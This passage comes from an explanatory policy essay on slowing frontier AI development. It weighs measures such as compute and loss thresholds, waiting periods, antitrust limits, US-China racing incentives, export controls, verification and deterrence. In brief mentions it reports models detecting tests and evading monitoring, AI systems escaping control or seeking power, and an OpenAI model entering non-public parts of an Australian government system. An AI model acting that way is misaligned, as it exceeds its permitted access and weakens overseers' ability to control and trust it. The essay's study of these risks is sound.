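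A fixed threshold also gets looser every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient annually, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) concludes that monitoring only the largest computing clusters may soon miss dangerous projects. Legislators could lower the threshold on a schedule, but they would have to guess how fast algorithms will improve.

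### Measuring what a model has learned

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure: a model's loss in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict text. Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. At a loss of 0.90, the model is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.5 equally likely options (e^0.90 ≈ 2.5). At 0.69, the number of options falls to two. Pachocki wants developers to agree on levels of loss they won't go below until they have reached specific milestones in understanding and monitoring AI.

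Unlike training compute, pretraining loss reflects better algorithms as well as bigger models. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

Kaplan welcomed the idea but doubted that loss could serve as a limit by itself. Much of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which loss doesn't capture. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, gives some examples using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

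| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss, but o1 and o3 were more capable, so a limit on loss would have stopped the least capable of the three first. Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

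Developers could also manipulate the number. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so appear less advanced than it was. They think a limit on loss would help, but less than other proposals. Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because each divides text into pieces differently and a model that uses smaller pieces has a lower loss per piece.

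Capability tests come closest to measuring what the public cares about, and Amodei now prefers thresholds based on them over limits on computing. Under such thresholds, a developer can earn permission to continue by making its model safer, whereas a cap on computing treats careful and careless companies alike. But tests miss abilities that nobody thought to look for, and models can increasingly detect tests. Kaplan therefore suggests combining measures of general ability, a model's skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up research.

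### Measuring what a company does

A regulator could instead measure how much computing power each company uses for capability research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company record what all its chips are doing, classify the work and publish the totals every two weeks. An outside auditor would then check the totals. In their example, a company slows down by cutting the share of its computing power used for capability research from 66% to 20%. Most of the rest serves customers, so the company can keep earning money.

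The classification would cause many disputes because some work, such as a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning, might improve both safety and performance. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also helps safety. This makes cheating harder but would discourage some useful safety work. They estimate that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to evade the rule, for example by renting chips elsewhere.

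A limit on the share of computing used for capability research also has to account for growth in total computing. If a company cut that share from 66% to 20% but tripled its total, it would use only 9% less computing for capability research than before. Better algorithms could easily make up the difference.

A waiting period avoids most of these problems because a regulator only has to count days. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) explains how it could work. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of the model. Until the wait is over, the developer may use that version only for safety testing. The auditor can later check the hash against the model employees are using.

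The rule would still need a test for which models are new enough to count, and it might gain less time than it appears to. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by 37. Research continued during each wait with the previous model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. A rough linear extrapolation from these two results suggests that gaining one year would require a wait of about six months.

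### Antitrust law

Companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and a promise to release better products more slowly could count as one. This is probably one reason Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging".

Safety is a weak defence to an antitrust charge. In 1978 an engineers' society told the Supreme Court that it stopped its members from competing on price because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected this argument, reasoning that the law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

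An agreement between AI companies to slow down would deserve suspicion, because it could protect their profits and outsiders might struggle to tell whether it also protected the public. The car industry offers precedents. In 1969 the US government accused the largest American car makers of conspiring for years to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

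A law that sets the limit largely avoids the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. They can also lobby for such a law together. Congress could also exempt specific safety agreements, ideally with an official present and a public record of what the companies decided. Meanwhile, each company can set and publish its own limits, as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do with their data on loss. If others follow without agreeing to, they are on safer legal ground, but nothing stops them from changing their minds.

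### Do the rules protect incumbents?

Economists use the term regulatory capture for rules that end up serving the industry they were supposed to control. Some critics suspect that leading AI companies want expensive safety rules because smaller rivals can't afford them. Karpf makes a version of this charge when he writes that Amodei wants the government to require practices Anthropic already has.

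Regulation can discourage new competitors. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the EU's privacy law took effect, and that the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the missing apps may have been bad for privacy, but others would have been useful.

Amodei's proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which spend so much on each model that audits would add little to the cost. They would also give the government power to stop Anthropic's own training runs, which a company that wanted only to block small competitors would have little reason to propose. But a limit on speed could still protect whichever company was ahead when the limit began, since its rivals would have less chance to overtake it. A capability threshold is fairer in this respect, because the leader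 reaches it first.

Incumbents can also benefit from having no rules. The accord lets the largest companies design their own controls and choose their auditors. Karpf would rather see existing law enforced more aggressively, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies responsible for the harm they cause.

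### The case against regulating now

Critics of early regulation argue that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. California chose its threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2025, and within about a year it failed to cover important models. A detailed list of required safeguards could become just as outdated and leave companies working on old dangers instead of current ones. This supports Wildavsky's case for trial and error.

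Delay also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If advanced AI would eventually prevent 5% of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, and a 60-day waiting period postponed this by 126 days, about a million more people would die. If the catastrophe would kill everyone on Earth, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused as long as it reduced the risk by more than about 0.013 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, the reduction would have to be more than about one percentage point. Nobody has measured these numbers, and people who disagree about regulation often disagree about them.

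Some critics worry more about the government than about the companies. An official who can stop a training run could favour a political ally or demand changes that have nothing to do with safety. Courts and published criteria would limit this danger, but they would also slow the agency when it needed to act quickly.

Waiting for better knowledge is also risky. In 1980 the social scientist David Collingridge observed that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects, and that by the time they understand them, it has often become too entrenched to change. Legislators could respond by passing the requirements that depend least on prediction, such as reporting incidents and giving evaluators access, and by letting an agency revise the thresholds. They could also make any speed limit expire after two years unless Congress renewed it, so that supporters would have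 to show what companies had done with the extra time.

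## What can be done when the rivals are in different countries?

A speed limit on AI development passed by Congress would not bind developers in Beijing or Hangzhou. Suppose American companies are four months ahead, roughly the lag researchers have measured for open-weight models. If they halved their pace and Chinese companies kept going at full speed, the lead would be gone in eight months. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because slower American progress would give them less to copy.

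### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In a passage quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), he wrote that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that the free world's survival would be at stake. He also thought a comfortable lead would make the United States safer, because it could use part of that lead for safety work.

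Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they set out the four assumptions behind it:

1. Somebody can build AGI soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its rivals don't can dominate them. This is known as a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security depends heavily on which country gets that advantage.
4. A rival is already racing or probably will.

Supporters add that earlier AGI would bring its benefits sooner, and that alignment researchers need advanced systems to study. If the second point is right, a slowdown would also slow alignment research and improve safety less than it seems to.

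People who accept these assumptions can still disagree about how much restraint a country can risk. In testimony to the US Senate in June, Feith (2026) said that America must win the AI race with China. Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and wants to keep export controls, but he also wants to slow American companies and coordinate with China on safety. He has written that the United States need not lose its lead through coordinated pacing. That can be true only if the lead is large enough that the United States could lose part of it and still be ahead, or if something slows Chinese companies about as much as the law slows American ones.

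### The case against racing

*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the more power countries expect superintelligence to give them, the more reason they have to race and the more dangerous the race becomes. If superintelligence would let one country dominate all the others, its rivals have good reason to attack before the project succeeds. A system that could defeat any army might also escape its makers' control, and a government that did control it could dominate its own citizens as easily as foreigners.

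Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that alignment would directly remove only one of the dangers. The winners could still misuse an aligned system, or competition could push people to gradually hand over power to AI systems. Laws, treaties and institutions could help with these problems, but they take time, and racing reduces the time available. It also leaves less time for technical work. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as much time to study each generation of models before the next one arrives.

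They also doubt that finishing first would be decisive. AI at a hypothetical 30th level of capability might dominate a country at the 15th level but not one at the 29th. A rival close behind can steal the leader's weights or sabotage its data centres. AI that rapidly improved itself might open up a large lead anyway, but that is also when its developers would be most likely to lose control of it.

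Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that two rivals could each expect to win a war, because AI capability is harder to measure than the number of planes and missiles a country has. They add that faster warfare could tempt rivals to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a partial precedent for automating such decisions.

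Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless software development. They are less confident that a country would hold back if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could also make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

The case against racing is weakest when the rival is certain to race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do in that case. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because each country's choice affects the other's.

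### How the two sides rank the outcomes

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the ranking that makes racing attractive and revise it in three steps. Higher numbers are better for the country making the choice, and only their order is meant to matter.

| Outcome | Racing view | Racing is more dangerous | Winning is also less decisive | Cooperation is also possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
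| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The racing view is a prisoner's dilemma, and the final ranking is an assurance game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing stops being the dominant choice once winning is less decisive. But with those payoffs, a country still never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

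The conclusion therefore depends on the last revision, in which cooperation and deterrence make joint restraint more valuable. Taken literally, the final numbers mean that a country should hold back when it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same.

All four rankings treat being left behind as the worst outcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge in a footnote that human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. In that case, a country might do better not to race even if its rival did, if joining in would add enough to the risk of extinction.

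### How one probability can reverse the choice

An example with invented numbers shows what the decision depends on. Each country scores a catastrophe at 0, domination by its rival at 20, a balance of power at 80 and its own dominance at 100. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if both countries hold back, 20% if one races and 30% if both do. If a race does not end in catastrophe, the winner has a 50% chance of dominating. If both countries race, they are equally likely to win.

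| Outcome | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.95 × 80 | 76 |
| One's own country races alone | 0.8 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80) | 72 |
| Both race | 0.7 × (0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.5 × 80) | 49 |
| Only the rival races | 0.8 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 80) | 40 |

If the rival has a 20% chance of racing, holding back scores 0.8 × 76 + 0.2 × 40 = 68.8 and racing scores 0.8 × 72 + 0.2 × 49 = 67.4, so holding back is slightly better. At 50%, holding back scores 58.0 and racing scores 60.5, so racing is better. The two scores are equal at about 31%.

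The other two probabilities can reverse it too:

| Chance that the rival races | Other change | Hold back | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | **68.8** | 67.4 |
| 50% | None | 58.0 | **60.5** |
| 50% | The winner dominates 10% of the time | **67.6** | 60.1 |
| 50% | The risk of catastrophe is 40% if both race | **58.0** | 57.0 |
| 20% | All risks of catastrophe are a fifth as large | 73.0 | **82.3** |

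Two officials could agree on the values and the logic but still disagree about racing because one thinks loss of control is less likely.

These calculations treat the rival's behaviour as fixed. Suppose instead that the rival has a 50% chance of racing if one's own country races, and a lower chance if one's own country holds back. Holding back is then better if it reduces the rival's chance of racing to 43% or less, so even a small influence on the rival can outweigh the advantage of racing.

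### Is China racing?

In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought no race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were giving away many of their best models. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

This evidence has limits because a company can race without much help from its government, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as his company's goal. Outsiders might also miss a secret state project.

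China has to make the same judgment about the United States, where the public evidence points more clearly to a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese official using the example above could easily put the chance of the United States racing above 31% and decide that China should race too.

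### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In a paper describing two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic attributes the democracies' lead in computing power to these controls and to American and allied innovation. Controls don't need China's consent, and a longer lead gives American developers more room to be careful.

BIS (2026), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers the controls, announced a rule on 15 November meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting chips in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licences for chips in data centres that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China. It also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,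 Brazil and Thailand.

The delay a chip shortage causes depends on how fast algorithms improve. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, a developer with a fifth of the leader's computing power needs about 18 months of such progress to train an equally good model. It could catch up sooner by copying the leader's model or renting chips abroad. Controls also limit how many customers the developer can serve and how many experiments it can run, even if it eventually matches the leader's model.

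Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, argues against the controls in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticises the idea that whoever reaches AGI first wins everything. Controls can persuade Beijing that Washington wants to hold China back permanently, and they encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would make later controls less effective. In some of the race models described earlier, a wide lead lowers the risk when the rivals are only mildly hostile but raises it when they are very hostile. A policy that widens the lead and increases hostility could therefore raise or lower the risk.

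The United States could also use the controls in negotiations, by offering to relax them if China accepted limits that inspectors could check. If it relaxed them for trade concessions instead, it would give up part of its lead without making anyone safer.

### Verified limits on computing and training

A promise to slow down is of little use if the other side can break it without being detected. Verification means checking whether a country is keeping its promise, and enforcement means penalizing it if it isn't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that few concrete proposals exist for enforcing an AI agreement between major powers, though severe economic sanctions are one possibility.

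Verification is easier for equipment than for ideas:

| What inspectors want to know | How they could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images, heat and electricity use | Small or disguised sites |
| How many advanced chips a country has | Factory records and inspections | Smuggled chips and chips sold before counting began |
| What the chips are doing | Training records and samples of data from the chips | False records and work on undeclared chips |
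| Whether algorithms have improved | No reliable method | Methods that researchers keep secret |
| Whether a copy of a model exists | No reliable method | Weights on a few storage drives |

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what chips are doing. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep records of its training runs. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the snapshots matched the records.

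The sample need not be large. If a country secretly used 1,000 of its 100,000 declared chips and inspectors examined 300 at random, they would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one of the 1,000. But if the 1,000 chips were in an undeclared building, checking declared chips would never find them, so the country's chips have to be counted first.

Inspections can also reveal commercial or military secrets, so both countries would want equipment that proves compliance without disclosing much else. Neither would want to rely on equipment the other had designed alone. And if algorithms keep improving, a fixed limit on computing allows more capable models every year, just as it does within one country.

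*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, from the newsletter amodo, argues that verification tools would let both countries slow down without trusting each other blindly. The Washington think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. Neither country would have to commit to a slowdown yet, but this preparation would make one practical sooner if they later decided they needed it.

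### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries that can't agree on limits might still restrain each other with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one country tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project. They could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Because each country would know this in advance, none would make the attempt.

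The proposal needs neither a treaty nor trust, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that it could buy time for safety work and negotiation. But they see several ways it could fail:

- Better security could make sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective and leave only missiles.
- Deterrence works only if every major power believes that the others would really attack.
- Bombing a data centre doesn't destroy the algorithms, and as these improve, a dangerous project will need fewer chips and become easier to hide.
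- Countries might train their AI systems to defeat human rivals, which could make the systems more likely to seek power for themselves.

False alarms could be just as dangerous. Suppose that two of a rival's 100 large data centres contain forbidden projects. Intelligence agencies have a 90% chance of flagging each of these and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. On average they will flag 1.8 sites with forbidden projects and 4.9 without, so about 73% of the sites a government might attack contain no forbidden project.

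Nuclear deterrence mostly avoids this problem because it threatens retaliation after a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else. MAIM requires a country to attack first, based on its best guess about what is happening inside a building. The threat could still be useful if sabotage remained possible and inspections improved those guesses. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think deterrence and cooperation might complement each other, because deterrence could give countries more time to find solutions and cooperation could help them make more progress in that time.

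### The hotline between Washington and Beijing

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and China's State Council calls it AI. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

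Before Trump and Xi met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the agreement was less specific.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what happens after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

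Such accidents already cross borders. EconoTimes also reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. Australia is an American ally. If the model had entered a Chinese government system instead, officials in Beijing might have had only hours to decide whether the United States was attacking them.

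A hotline would let Washington explain what had happened, but Beijing would know that a real attacker might give the same explanation. The hotline would be more useful if the two sides agreed in advance to share evidence, such as records of what the model had done. It would reduce the danger from misunderstandings without slowing either country's AI development.

### Where the two governments stand

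When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026). Trump said the same day that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). The new American chip rule also took effect that day. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that major disputes over AI chips and export controls remain.

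Xi's statement is encouraging, but the country that is behind has an obvious reason to support limits on the one that is ahead. American proposals that would preserve an American lead invite the same suspicion of self-interest. Either government would give much stronger evidence of sincerity by accepting inspections at home.

China already regulates AI services for the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion. They mostly regulate content and do not cover models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China, so they could miss a dangerous model that a company used only for its own research.

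Chinese guidance covers frontier risks more directly. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a Chinese standards committee released in September 2025, discusses loss of human control and the misuse of AI to build weapons, but it is not binding. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments. These documents give the two governments some common vocabulary for the talks, though neither limits how capable a model can be.

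### Chinese open-weight models

Open-weight models complicate the idea of a race between nations. When a Chinese company publishes a strong model, American companies can use it too, so China gains much less of an advantage over them. This makes winning less decisive and is one reason to doubt that China is pursuing dominance through AI.

Publishing model weights also makes it harder to keep an agreement between two governments effective. If both governments froze new training, developers elsewhere could still improve the models that companies had already published. An agreement would therefore have to cover releasing weights as well as training them. For example, both countries could require companies to test a model for dangerous hacking and biological abilities before publishing it. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, which suggests that companies can do at least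 some testing and still publish.

Limits on publishing model weights would bind both sides, since American companies publish weights too, but they could hurt China more. Chinese companies have used open-weight models to win foreign users, who can run the models on their own chips. Export controls make it harder for Chinese companies to get enough chips to serve those users themselves, so the controls may give China another reason to resist limits on publication.

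### Lessons from nuclear arms control

Even bitter rivals can agree on limits that serve them both. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Advanced chips, like nuclear material, come from a small number of very expensive facilities that governments can monitor.

Negotiators also learned to limit treaties to what they could check. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. The equivalent for AI would be to begin with large data centres and leave algorithms for later. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the danger of doing without inspections, since the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme.

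In other ways, AI is harder to limit than missiles were. A trained model, unlike a warhead, can be copied over the internet, and a limit on computing power becomes weaker each year as algorithms improve. Governments owned the missiles, whereas private companies build most frontier AI and sell it to millions of customers. But if both governments came to believe that their own AI systems might try to escape, which missiles don't, each would have a reason to slow down that didn't depend on trusting the other.

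Arms control was also slow. The first treaty limiting missile defences and the accompanying agreement on long-range missiles took two and a half years to negotiate, from 1969 to 1972. Frontier developers now release several generations of models in that time, so inspectors would need working tools before the negotiations began.
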